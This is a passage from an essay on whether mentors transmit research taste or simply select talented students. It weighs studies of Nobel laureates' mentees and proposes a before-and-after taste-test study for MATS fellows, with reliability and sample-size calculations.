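Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates suggest that promising people recognise each other early. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of the laureates had been selective in choosing a mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them won. If promising people do recognise each other early, part of the effect that Ma and colleagues found comes from selection on taste.

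Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students started out equal. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and the students with available IQ scores showed no significant difference. But neither check measures taste, and the groups' early records differed. The future prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations for about ten years after graduation (28 a year compared with 37) and then overtook the others.

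In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi suggests that uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while other scientists take longer to see the value of bolder ideas. He may be right, but students who prefer risky problems may also have chosen mentors who share that preference. Contacts could also matter, since Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research showing that prizes stay within narrow networks of winners and the people they train.

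The delay makes it hard to check a test of research taste against early papers. An evaluation of these scientists five years after graduation would have favoured the wrong group.

Another finding fits Nanda's account better. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues think mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose and frame a problem, which students can apply to new subjects. But the ablest students may simply become independent sooner.

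Evidence on the timing of mentorship is ambiguous too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than doctoral ones. This may be because people still have a lot to learn after a doctorate, or because mentors choose more accurately at that stage, when they have more of a record to judge.

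Randomly assigning students to mentors would settle much of this. Ma and colleagues consider it impossible because it could harm students' careers. That objection is weaker when two mentors want the same fellow and the fellow has no preference between them. MATS could choose the mentor at random in such cases and, after several cohorts, compare how much fellows improved under different mentors.

### A study that would separate the hypotheses

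A fellowship could measure novices' taste before and after supervised research, then see which measurement predicts their later work:

1. Before the programme, everyone takes a supervised taste test without AI help. Half take version A and half take version B. Nobody uses the scores to choose fellows or assign mentors.
2. In the same session, each person gets half an hour of feedback and then tries a new problem. The improvement is a rough measure of how they respond to feedback.
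3. The fellows do three months of research with a mentor. A comparison group does research alone, perhaps with small grants.
4. Everyone takes the other version of the test. Graders who have mentored none of them mark all the answers together, without knowing which came first.
5. Two or three years later, other researchers grade the best independent work that each person has done.

If people keep the same ranking, the two scores will agree closely and everyone will gain about the same amount. If people learn at different speeds, gains will vary widely, and those who improved most after half an hour of feedback should also gain most over three months. If supervision reduces the differences between people, scores will move closer together among the fellows but not in the comparison group, who worked alone. Starting scores would then predict later work mainly for the comparison group.

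The later grades also allow a more exact test. The fellowship could fit the model

later work = a + b × before + c × gain

Because the gain is the after score minus the before score, this is the same as

later work = a + (b − c) × before + c × after

If b equals c, only the final score matters. If c is larger, among people with the same final score, those who started lower do better later. Someone who rose from 40 to 70 would then be a better choice than someone who rose from 65 to 70, presumably because the first person is still learning faster.

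Measurement error could make it look as though supervision had narrowed the differences between fellows. The two parts of MATS's test imply a reliability of about 0.78. With that reliability, starting scores and gains would correlate at about −0.33 even if everyone truly improved by the same amount, because people who were unlucky the first time tend to do better the second. The comparison group would have the same problem, so the analysts should look for a more negative correlation among the fellows than in that group.

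Gains are also harder to measure than scores. If the before and after scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the gain is

(0.78 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56

If the grades for later work have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between gain and later work would appear as only 0.21. Detecting it would take about 170 fellows, or nearly one and a half MATS cohorts.

Mentors who can't wait three years could try a small version of the feedback test, adapted from an exercise that Nanda recommends for learning taste. The applicant rates 20 research ideas out of 10, hears the mentor's ratings and reasons, then rates 20 more. An engineer whose gap from the mentor's ratings shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.5 may be a better choice than a graduate whose gap stays at 2. Five ideas per round would be too few, because a couple of lucky guesses could produce the same improvement. Even with 20,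 the exercise mostly measures how quickly someone learns to agree with that mentor, so it would be safer to include some ideas that researchers have already tested.
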